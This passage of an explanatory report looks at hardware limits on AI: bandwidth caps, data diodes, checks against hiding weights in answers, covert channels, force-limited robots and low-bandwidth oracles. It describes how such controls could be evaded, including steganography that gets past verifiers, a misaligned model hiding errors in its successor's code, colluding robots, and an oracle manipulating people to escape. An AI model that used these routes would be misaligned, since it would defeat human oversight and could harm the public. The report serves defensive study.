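| Generating short videos | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. All inference traffic stayed below this once the models had loaded. Training with DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic still set off the alarm.

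Detecting a training run is easier than stopping it with a bandwidth cap. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would effectively stop the ordinary run, because its 10 terabytes would take 116 days to send, compared with about an hour and a half at the measured rate. But DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours. If the DiLoCo run would otherwise take about as long as the ordinary one, the cap would make it roughly 20 times slower, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

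The video result is reassuring, because Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out pictures and video. Images are only narrowly within the limit, and doubling the rate to one image per second would probably exceed it. Even for text, 1 megabyte per second is below the 1.4 that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a pod of 72 chips, so a real pod might need a higher limit or compressed text.

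They acknowledge that the meter, which was software running on the developer's own machines, was "trivially spoofable". It shows that the traffic differs, but it would prove little to a suspicious foreign government. In a separate 2026 prototype, Amodo put the limit in programmable network processors, which are harder for the main computer's software to alter.

The test also used only four chips. The text model fitted on one computer, so nearly all of its traffic was questions and answers. Commercial services often spread a model over dozens of chips in many computers, and the constant traffic between those computers would exceed the limit unless they were all in the same pod. The team did not test the irregular experiments that take up much of a real developer's computing time.

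Loading a model exceeded the limit here too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server that the inspectors trust could check the weights before passing them to the pod at full speed. Loading also moves data mostly in one direction, whereas training has to send updates both ways.

### Low-communication training in 2026

Low-communication training has improved quickly since Scher and Thiergart made their estimate. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion weights with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is hundreds of times faster than the limit proposed in July.

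In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each sent only the largest changes, heavily rounded, which made an update more than 146 times smaller.

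The chips were therefore training about 94.5 percent of the time. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the new model falls far short of today's best, but the result shows that the method works at a scale well beyond the laboratory.

Exchanging updates every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold reduces traffic about 4,400-fold. This is within the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, so it does not overturn their argument. But their allowance now looks less cautious than it did in 2024, when they had to extrapolate from much smaller models.

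The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a bandwidth cap would slow such a run. At 32 bits per number, an update for 72 billion weights is 288 gigabytes, or about 2 gigabytes after compression. With 20 participants, each has to download the other 19 compressed updates every round, about 37 gigabytes in total. At 1 megabyte per second, this would take more than ten hours and make the whole run about 30 times slower.

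A fixed cap of 1 megabyte per second is therefore too high for a pod of eight chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that eight chips need only about 160 kilobytes per second to serve text. A cap at that level would slow the training run about 180-fold. Regulators would do better to base the cap on the number of chips in the pod and revise it as training methods improve.

Other methods reduce the traffic when several computers share one copy of a model. Chips that divide up a long text have to exchange data, and *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress that data by more than 95 percent. With this compression, training over links of 300 megabits per second progressed as fast as conventional training over links of 100 gigabits per second.

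*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model over the internet in 40 days. The researchers divided the model into seven stages, so that no contributor had to hold all of it, and cut the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on Nvidia H100 chips in one place.

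### Pods too small to hold the next model

Restricting a pod's memory as well as its links can also strengthen the limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes pods just large enough to run today's biggest models. Its example is a rack of 72 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, to run a model that Lucid estimates has 6 trillion weights.

Training takes several times more memory than inference because the chips must also store gradients and running statistics for each weight. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, so a single copy would fill 36 racks. The parts of that copy would have to exchange data over the slow links throughout every training step. DiLoCo reduces traffic between copies, but not within one.

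Lucid would cap each pod at 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's limit, to leave room for images and long conversations. A router would also send each user's request to a random pod, making it harder for pods to work together. Lucid estimates that training the larger model would then need at least 350 times as much chip time, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. An AI model produced the detailed estimates, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against an attacker.

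*Agora* gives reason to doubt the lower figure, which assumes that developers can compress the traffic between parts of a model only about fourfold. If the hundredfold compression that worked at 8.6 billion weights also worked at 60 trillion, the estimate would fall from about 350 to 15. Nobody has shown that such compression works at that scale, but an international agreement could not safely assume that it doesn't.

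The design would also burden honest developers. A pod could only run inference, so agents would have to run their web searches and programs elsewhere, and researchers could not adjust models inside it.

### Training that needs little traffic

An interconnect limit does not stop training inside a single pod. At the speeds Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod of 128 chips would take about 23 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, but only about 11 days to train a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Lucid likewise does not claim to stop training of models that fit in one pod. Covenant-72B would fit easily, and each participant in its training run averaged traffic well below Lucid's cap.

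A developer can also improve an existing model without a large training run. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time on inference, attempting tasks, and its weights change comparatively rarely. In partial fine-tuning, the developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If the extra weights numbered a thousandth of the 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, each update would be 1.3 gigabytes instead of 1.3 terabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method and acknowledge that the bandwidth limit may not work against these methods.

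Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may come to spend most of their computing on having models write training material for other models. An interconnect limit would allow this, because writing the material is inference. The limit is therefore better suited to preventing the training of large new models from scratch than to stopping AI progress in general.

The protection from slow links may also be temporary. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work under such limits, if they could find them at all. Governments could use that year to build stronger safeguards into the chips. The guess assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up the research. If it is, governments might have much less time. For a lasting halt, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends restricting both computing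 power and research on algorithms, so that progress in one does not cancel the limits on the other.

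## How can anyone check that a data limit has no gaps?

Anyone who relies on a data limit has to check that the known link stays under its cap and that data has no other way out. Engineers can test the link with ordinary instruments, but ruling out other paths always rests partly on judgement, because no instrument can search a whole building for every path that data might take.

### Testing the link itself

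The simplest test is to send data into the link as fast as possible and measure how much comes out. The result holds only while nobody can change the rate, so the transmitter should have no faster mode.

A thief who controls the sending computer might still try a cleverer code that packs more bits into each signal. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that every noisy channel has a ceiling that no code can beat:

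C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range that gets through, in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose a filter made of coils and capacitors passes a range only 1,000 hertz wide, and the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise. The capacity is then about 10 kilobits per second. Making the signal ten times as powerful raises the capacity only to about 13 kilobits per second. Real filters let a little through at other frequencies, so the tester has to measure that leakage too.

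Meters can then confirm that the link stays within its cap in daily use. Redwood Research suggests optical splitters, passive devices that divide the light in a fibre so that several meters receive the same traffic. If the meters come from different manufacturing processes, a backdoor in one is unlikely to affect the others, and a difference between their readings is a warning sign. Each meter can be very simple, with no network connection and a display that staff read. On a 16-kilobit-per-second link, the total on the display should never rise by more than 173 megabytes a day.

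Independent meters can still make the same mistake. A meter that counts only well-formed packets would miss data in any other form, so at least one should record the raw signal. The meters also need to be unable to transmit, because a splitter carries light in both directions.

### Links that carry data one way

Most of the data a model needs is inbound, such as questions, documents and software updates. But an ordinary inbound connection also sends data out, because the receiving computer confirms what it gets. It typically sends one 40-byte acknowledgement for every two 1,500-byte packets. Loading data at 1 gigabit per second therefore produces about 13 megabits per second of outgoing traffic, roughly 800 times the cap of 16 kilobits per second that would protect a trillion-weight model for two years.

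A data diode removes this return path. The sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector. The detector turns light into an electric current but cannot send a signal back along the fibre, whatever commands the receiving computer gives it.

A firewall gives no such assurance. It is a computer with two-way connections on both sides and software that controls which packets may pass. Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can change the firewall's rules. They add that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws that nobody has yet fixed.

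Story and den Besten built a diode from about $70 of parts, whereas some commercial ones cost more than $100,000. They used a fibre splitter to join two converters that turn electrical network signals into light. One branch led to the receiving converter, and the other looped back to the sending converter, which would not transmit without an incoming signal. They connected no fibre to the receiving converter's transmitter and covered its port with electrical tape.

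The receiver of a one-way link cannot request a lost packet again, so the software has to avoid losses or repair them. Story and den Besten tested each configuration with 10,000 transfers of 1 gigabit. On Linux computers, 99.99 percent of the losses in their baseline tests came from the receiving program reading data too slowly, not from the fibre. Depending on the program, the fastest settings with no failed transfers took between 1.61 and 3.98 seconds per transfer, or roughly 250 to 620 megabits per second. Their own program, pydiode, can send every block of data twice, and it finishes by sending a digital fingerprint that reveals any error.

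A 2-terabyte model would take about seven hours to cross a link running at 620 megabits per second. That is fast enough to load a model into a protected site, but the link could carry a model out just as quickly if someone installed it the wrong way round. An inspector also has to examine the converters, because some fibre equipment uses two colours of light to send and receive over a single strand.

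The tests covered only two kinds of computer, and the Apple machines crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending. A crash interrupts the data but does not let data flow backwards through the diode. Reliability over longer transfers is less certain, because even 10,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and a 2-terabyte model is 16,000 times as large as one test transfer.

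The test computers also had ordinary two-way cables. One connected the sender directly to the receiver, to control the experiment, and others led to the campus network. These cables did not matter in a study of reliability, but a thief could have used them to bypass the diode.

If no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even when an attacker controls every computer inside. Story and den Besten trace this principle to the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical description of secure computers from 1973. An AI service cannot meet this condition because it has to send out answers. A developer could use a fast diode for incoming data and a second, capped diode for answers. This would at least stop outsiders from breaking in through the outgoing link.

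### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A thief could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. Karvonen proposed having a small language model read all outgoing text and flag anything that does not look natural. Even a filter that let 1 gigabyte of data through unchecked each day would help, because 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. But sixteenfold compression would reduce that to 125 days, and a careful thief could hide the data in text that reads normally.

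Hiding data in normal-looking text is called steganography. A language model makes this possible because it usually picks each token at random from several plausible ones. A thief who controls the choice can hide two bits by picking one of four plausible tokens.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, take away most of this freedom by checking the random picks. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should nearly always choose the same tokens again. The scheme has four steps:

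1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the answers, using a random choice that the thief cannot predict.
3. The server runs a trusted copy of the model over each selected answer and calculates how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. Staff investigate when there are too many implausible tokens.

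Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process every position at once. The verifier also needs to check only a small sample. If a site sends out a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages, and 1 percent of them contain stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would find about 1,000 of those containing stolen data each day.

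The rerun never matches perfectly, because of the same rounding differences that can garble compressed answers. In the team's experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering. If n different tokens could legitimately appear at a given position, a thief can hide at most log₂n bits there. If two tokens are possible at 2 percent of positions and only one at the rest, a thief can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token. A thief who could choose freely from the model's whole list of tokens could hide about 16 bits per token.

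Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On a model with 30 billion weights, the hidden capacity fell below 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would make an undetected theft more than 200 times slower.

This combines well with a bandwidth cap. If only 0.5 percent of the traffic can carry hidden data, the 12-day theft of the compressed trillion-weight model over a 1-megabit link would take more than six years. The protection is much weaker for a busy service without a tight cap. In the paper's example, a site sends out about 1 terabyte a day, and stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. But the calculation assumes that the weights can't be compressed, and sixteenfold compression would cut 200 days to less than two weeks.

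False alarms may be a practical problem. The paper's summary gives a rate below 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If a developer checked every token from a service that writes 100 billion a day, even the lower rate would wrongly flag 10 million a day. Staff would have to look for patterns across users or machines, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to each developer.

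The scheme also needs a log and a verification server that the thief has not compromised. The team suggests isolating the verifier, perhaps with almost no connection to the other machines. The check still runs in software, so it can support a hardware cap but not replace one.

The verifier is also weak against a misaligned model, because it checks only that the stated model produced the text. If that model had learned to hide messages in its answers, the trusted copy would produce the same messages and the check would pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. An ordinary chatbot cannot read its own weights, so this gap probably matters more for smaller secrets that appear in its prompts.

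### Lampson's confinement problem

For more than fifty years, computer scientists have been looking for a way to rule out other routes by which data could leave. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. An AI developer has much the same problem with a model it does not fully trust.

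Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can still leak data. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the computer so that another program can detect the change in speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a path that nobody intended for communication. It is one kind of side channel. Such a path may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code can get data through reliably as long as the program has any effect that the other side can observe.

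Lampson's surest remedy was to stop the program from communicating with any other program, including the operating system. This is impractical because the program could then do very little. The alternative is to list and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A modern data centre is far more complex than the computers of 1973. Where the drawbacks of blocking a channel are too great, Lampson suggested limiting how much data it can carry.

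The timing of messages on the capped link can act as a side channel, carrying data that a byte counter does not count. Transmitting at a constant rate, with filler when there is nothing to send, closes this side channel. Pydiode already pads its data this way, but for reliability. For containment, a separate device should do the padding, because a thief could alter a padding program on the sending computer. Redwood Research says that one trustworthy meter is enough to count the bytes, but that preventing leaks through timing may require that nobody has compromised the computers that operate the cable.

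### How fast a side channel has to be

The US military put numbers on the leakage it would tolerate. The Department of Defense (1985) issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, for judging the security of computers that handle classified information. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, since removing them can slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommends that designers provide a way to audit, where possible, any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

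The table applies these rates to secrets of different sizes. The model is the trillion-weight example after sixteenfold compression, and the last row is that model's two-year cap.

| Rate | Random 12-character password (80 bits) | Page of text (24,000 bits) | Compressed model (10¹² bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit/s | 13 minutes | 2.8 days | 317,000 years |
| 1 bit/s | 80 seconds | 6.7 hours | 32,000 years |
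| 100 bit/s | 0.8 seconds | 4 minutes | 317 years |
| 16 kbit/s | 0.005 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2 years |

A side channel that would be acceptable under the Orange Book can leak a password before anyone notices, but it is too slow to copy a large model. To copy the weights out in two years, a single channel would need to run at 160 times the book's "high" threshold.

But many channels together could do it. If each of 10,000 machines leaked 100 bits per second by a separate path, the total would be 1 megabit per second, and the copy would take 12 days. At 1 bit per second each, it would take about three years. A thief would find it hard to receive so many faint signals and keep them apart, but a developer that wants a guarantee has to add up the capacity of every channel it knows of.

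A slow leak can also expose a lot of data if it carries an encryption key. The SL5 draft standard uses encrypted disks for large transfers. Someone who has copied one of these disks needs only its key to read it, and a typical 256-bit key would pass through a 1-bit-per-second channel in just over four minutes. The developer therefore has to guard the encrypted disks as carefully as the weights.

The Orange Book's figures are policy thresholds rather than measurements. Actual rates depend on distance and noise, and two programs that share a chip can usually exchange data much faster than two machines in separate rooms. Modern chips are far faster than those of 1985, so their side channels may be faster too. A developer would therefore have to measure the channels in its own equipment.

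For its higher security classes, the Orange Book required a systematic search for such channels. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes the aim as finding illicit leaks, "hopefully all" of them. The guide does not explicitly cover networks, though Gligor considers the issues similar. It also leaves out channels that only administrators can use, since, Gligor argues, administrators have easier ways to leak secrets. A developer that lets an AI administer its own servers cannot make the same exception.

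### Walls, people and parts

Physical barriers can block whole groups of side channels, including ones that nobody has identified. Redwood Research describes a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, surrounds the equipment.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its physical requirements on US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Special equipment conditions the power supply, because changes in how much electricity a computer uses can reveal what it is doing. Technicians remove or disable every wireless part, and any cable carrying the enclave's traffic out of the protected area runs through hardened conduit with alarms.

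Testers can measure a shield by placing a transmitter inside and a receiver outside. A shield that weakens signals by 60 decibels lets through a millionth of their power. In open air, this cuts the range at which a given receiver can detect them by a factor of 1,000, for example from 10 kilometres to 10 metres. The measurement applies only to the frequencies tested, and an open door or a damaged seal can make it invalid. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the equipment racks need. They also question whether certification by a company's own security staff gives outsiders much assurance.

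An employee can carry a model out of the building much faster than any side channel can leak it. The compressed trillion-weight model occupies 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Sending the same data over the 16-kilobit link would take two years.

Redwood Research therefore proposes that only people should ever leave the building, so even broken disks would stay inside. Guards would search and scan everyone on the way out, and staff would work in groups of five who watch one another. Redwood concedes that a non-metallic storage device might still get past the search. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times, and an escort for everyone else. These rules make theft harder for one dishonest employee but do not stop several who cooperate.

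The equipment may also contain a way for data to get out, such as a hidden radio or a chip altered in the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism on the chip. Their draft calls for X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical tests before critical parts enter service, and at intervals afterward. Encrypted traffic between sites has to go through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

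Inspecting a sample is much more likely to catch widespread tampering than a single altered part. If 1 percent of the parts in a large shipment contain a detectable backdoor, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one part in 100,000 is bad, the same inspection has a 0.3 percent chance. A shield can block a hidden radio that the inspectors missed, but it can't stop a backdoor from sending data through an approved cable.

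Developers can also pay people to try to get data out, and the SL5 draft calls for such tests at intervals that each organisation chooses. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that similar attempts succeed less than about 6 percent of the time. The result doesn't cover routes that none of the testers thought of. A developer can therefore measure the speed of its link, but can show only that other routes are unlikely. The tests are weaker evidence if the AI is better than the testers at finding such routes.

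## Which harms remain possible within the limits?

A weak robot can turn on a stove, and a slow network link can leak a password. Neither case meets condition 1, that the harm needs more than the limit allows, so even a perfectly enforced limit would not prevent the harm.

### What a weak robot can do with a tool

The strictest force limit in ISO/TS 15066 is 65 newtons, for sustained contact with the face. A robot that pushes with only 50 newtons, but through a blade tip of 1 square millimetre, produces a pressure of

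50 N / 1 mm² = 50 MPa

A 50-newton push with a knife can exert about 14 times the specification's pressure limit for a brief blow to the forearm. To stay within that limit, the robot could push with at most 3.6 newtons, too little to lift a full mug. A blunt knife might not pierce skin at 50 newtons, but a sharper point or a slicing movement needs less force.

A robot can also release energy that doesn't come from its motors. The table gives rough figures for three things an arm limited to 17 newtons and 8 watts could do.

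| Action | Work the robot does (J) | Energy released (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a 2-kilowatt burner for ten minutes | 0.2 | 1,200,000 |
| Sliding a pan with 3 litres of boiling water off a stove | 2 | 790,000 |
| Pushing a 2-kilogram flowerpot off a balcony 10 metres up | 1 | 200 |

Even the flowerpot lands with about four times the energy that usually began to fracture skulls in tests on cadaver heads. A robot can also do such things by mistake. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a camera image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and its contact with the gripper uncertain. A robot could therefore misjudge its grip on a pan and spill it.

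Other harms need hardly any force. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, who might choke on it. A blueberry weighs about 2 grams, so a force limit would have to be below 0.02 newtons to prevent this. Locking a door takes a few newtons and may do no harm until there is a fire. The same movement that safely switches off a building's electricity during scheduled maintenance could be dangerous at any other time. A robot can also harm someone by failing to fetch their medicine, which takes no force.

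People can put separate limits on dangerous objects. A gas valve can close by itself after an hour, and a knife drawer can have a latch that takes 100 newtons to open if the robot can pull with only 65. Someone who depends on a robot for care can have an alarm button that works without it. But Sinha and colleagues think it isn't feasible to list every common-sense rule a household robot would need, so some hazards will remain.

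A force limit is still worth having, because a robot needs no tool to hit or crush someone nearby. A speed limit also gives people time to react. At 0.10 metres per second, a robot would take 40 seconds to carry a knife across a 4-metre kitchen.

### Many weak robots together

Seven robots that can each push with 65 newtons can together push with 455, slightly more than the 440 newtons at which a 75-kilogram person's shoes begin to slip. The group could therefore pin that person against a wall. Three of the robots pressing on someone's chest would exceed the specification's limit for sustained contact there, though each would pass a contact test by itself. Twelve could lift a 75-kilogram patient out of bed, which would be useful, but a group that strong would be about as dangerous as one strong robot.

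Condition 2 therefore has to cover the total force of all the robots that can reach the same person. Seven robots are unlikely to pin someone by accident, but robots running the same model might coordinate. Sinha and colleagues list collusion among the long-term risks of such robots and note that the robots could communicate through speech and gestures. Removing their radios would therefore not entirely prevent collusion.

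Robots in different buildings could also do harm by acting together. If a million of them each switched on a 2-kilowatt oven at the same moment, electricity demand would jump by 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Switching on an oven would take each robot only a few newtons of force, and the robots could coordinate using only their clocks.

A person can usually walk away from a few slow robots, and a household can limit how many it owns. To guard against a coordinated fleet, a manufacturer can release updates gradually, so that a faulty or hostile version reaches only some of the robots before someone notices. This safeguard depends on the manufacturer's computers, and limiting the strength of the robots' motors does not make it more reliable.

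### Harmful messages that fit through a slow link

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in January 2003, was 376 bytes long. A 2-terabyte model is about five billion times as large. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the worm infected at least 75,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft database software that the company had already patched. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It only copied itself, but the traffic disrupted cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

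The Slammer worm, including its headers, fit in a single 404-byte packet. A link capped at 16 kilobits per second, slow enough to protect a trillion-weight model from theft for two years, could send that packet in 0.2 seconds. Slammer guessed addresses at random, and at this rate it might have taken two or three hours to find its first victim. An AI that already knew a vulnerable address would need only one packet. The infected machines would then send further copies over their own connections, which the cap does not cover. At its peak, Slammer sent 55 million packets per second, or nearly 180 gigabits per second.

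A developer can partly block this route by letting the link carry only text for people to read, which stops the AI from sending packets directly to other computers. Customers could still run programs the model has written for them. Catching a worm after its release may be too late, since the earliest filtering of Slammer began long after it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast must be automatic.

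For a short secret, even a data rate of zero can be misleading. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe an imaginary channel on which the first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) → 0 as n grows

Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described a channel that has zero capacity by the usual definition but delivers 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but 100 bits are more than enough for a random 12-character password. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed judging a channel by how well it carries a short message as well as by its capacity.

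Passwords therefore need protection other than a bandwidth cap. A leaked password does less lasting harm than stolen weights, because a company can change the password within minutes but cannot recall the weights, which the thief can copy to any number of machines.

Dangerous advice is also short. A threat of a dozen words takes about 250 bits, and a page of instructions takes about a hundred times as many. Such advice is hard to filter because it may help honest users as well as criminals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed some when the user claimed to be the likely target. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical treatment of the problem.

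In one model, a defender and an attacker play a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing ability, and an AI gives advice without knowing who will use it. In almost all such games, someone who has the defender's best strategy can provably work out the attacker's best strategy fairly easily. So if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, advice that always gives the defender the best strategy also always gives the attacker one.

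In a simpler example from the paper, two players look for treasure in one of two places. A player who alone chooses correctly gets all of it, and otherwise they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender gets three-quarters on average, but if both hear the advice, each gets half.

The two sides' interests are rarely so completely opposed in real conflicts, and Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which revealing part of the information helps only the defender. The result still suggests that a developer should try to learn who is asking, since neither a data cap nor a content filter identifies whom the AI is helping.

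### Using a model without copying it

An intruder who breaks into a data centre may not need a copy of the weights, because they can give work to the model already running there. If someone secretly used 1 percent of a 16-kilobit-per-second link, the model could send them about 860,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of six novels. Some harmful work would not have to cross the link. For example, the intruder could have the model hide errors in the code for its successor, and a misaligned model could do the same on its own.

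Redwood Research lists unauthorised use of a model on its developer's own chips among the remaining concerns about its upload-limit proposal. It considers such use far less bad than theft of the weights, though still capable of causing "huge problems", and guesses that defenders could make it hard to continue for long undetected. This seems reasonable when the culprit is an outsider, who has to keep returning, takes up the developer's chips and loses access once staff find and close the way in. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model privately for years and remove its safeguards. A misaligned model that is supposed to be running in the data centre is harder to notice than an intruder, because it can do harm in the course of its normal work.

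Bandwidth limits can also force a thief to come to the building. Redwood Research mentions drilling through the walls, smuggling out storage devices and planting a small robot during construction that later drills its way out with the data. It still considers forcing attackers to use such methods "a big win". A criminal abroad can try to hack thousands of companies at little risk, but someone who drills through a wall has to be there and may be arrested. This would be less of an obstacle for a state with spies on the staff. A model without a body would need human help and might try to persuade people to provide it.

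### An AI allowed only a few bits

A very short answer gives an AI little opportunity to persuade. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presented considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper by Armstrong, describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people may fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the answers. It still considers them strictly safer than AIs that can act freely.

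In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can only choose from a list of answers prepared in advance. As a deliberate worst case, they assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and can always find at least one message that would eventually lead to its release. An AI that may write anything will send that message, but the low-bandwidth oracle can't because the message isn't on its list.

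Choosing one of N prepared answers carries

log₂N bits

A yes or no carries 1 bit, a choice among 32 answers carries 5, and a choice among about a million carries 20. The limit could be physical, such as a panel of five lamps, each on or off, that can show only 32 different answers. The panel would have to show an answer every time, at a fixed moment, so that neither timing nor silence could carry extra information.

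In one of their examples, the list contains companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. After the week, the oracle receives a reward of

(N − r) / (N − 1)

where r is the chosen company's rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. No single answer can contain a worm, an argument or a useful part of the model's weights. Short answers can still be useful, as Rinberg and colleagues showed when ten yes-or-no replies from a large model gave a small one a little help.

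Giving an answer can also make it come true. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, even a poor choice may end up performing best. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. In their simulation of a related design, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicted 6.

If nobody can inspect every answer in advance, the designer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, but it is at most about 250 bits, the length of the dozen-word threat. It may be much less, because a 20-bit answer lets the AI pick one option from a million.

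Suppose the list contains a million chemical compounds, ten of which are unexpectedly dangerous. A random choice would be dangerous one time in 100,000, but a hostile AI that knew which ten could choose one every time. A person who spent one minute checking each compound would need more than eight working years to finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives a similar example in which picking at random from a heap of apples with one rotten apple is very likely safe, but choosing too selectively may lead to the rotten one.

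*Embedded Agency* discusses a compromise called quantilization, which chooses at random among options that are good enough. In the example, the AI could shortlist its 10,000 top-ranked compounds, and a separate device inside the box could pick one at random. Even if all ten dangerous compounds were on the shortlist, the risk would be 0.1 percent. With a shortlist of 100 it would be 10 percent, and with ten it could be 100 percent. The paper warns that narrowing the selection will seem to improve the results while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy list of options would come from.

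### Why repeated questions add up

Someone can get a long message out of a yes-or-no oracle by asking for one bit at a time. The Slammer worm is 3,008 bits long, so extracting it would take 3,008 answers, or 151 if each answer carried 20 bits. A counter that stops the oracle after a set number of questions would limit how much information it can give out, much as a cap on total data limits what can leave through a network link.

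An oracle that planned ahead could also spread a harmful message across several answers that each look innocent. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to prevent this by making the reward episodic, meaning that the oracle chooses each answer only for the reward that answer will earn. It would then gain nothing by working toward an escape that depends on several later answers.

Using several oracles can allow a dangerous message that is too long for any one of them to send. Suppose the designer trusts answers of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. One oracle could give the first 5 bits and another the rest. This is safe if the designer can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If the halves can only be checked together, each oracle may gain by supplying half of a dangerous message, expecting the other to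 complete it.

Readers of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online post about the work, questioned the episodic reward, and one asked whether it simply assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its goal, so they can in theory make that goal episodic and train the oracle accordingly. This is a good answer for an AI whose goal someone writes down directly, but it is weaker for today's large models, which acquire their tendencies in training and may come to care about more than the next reward. Hardware can't enforce an oracle's indifference to the future the way it can enforce the panel of lamps.

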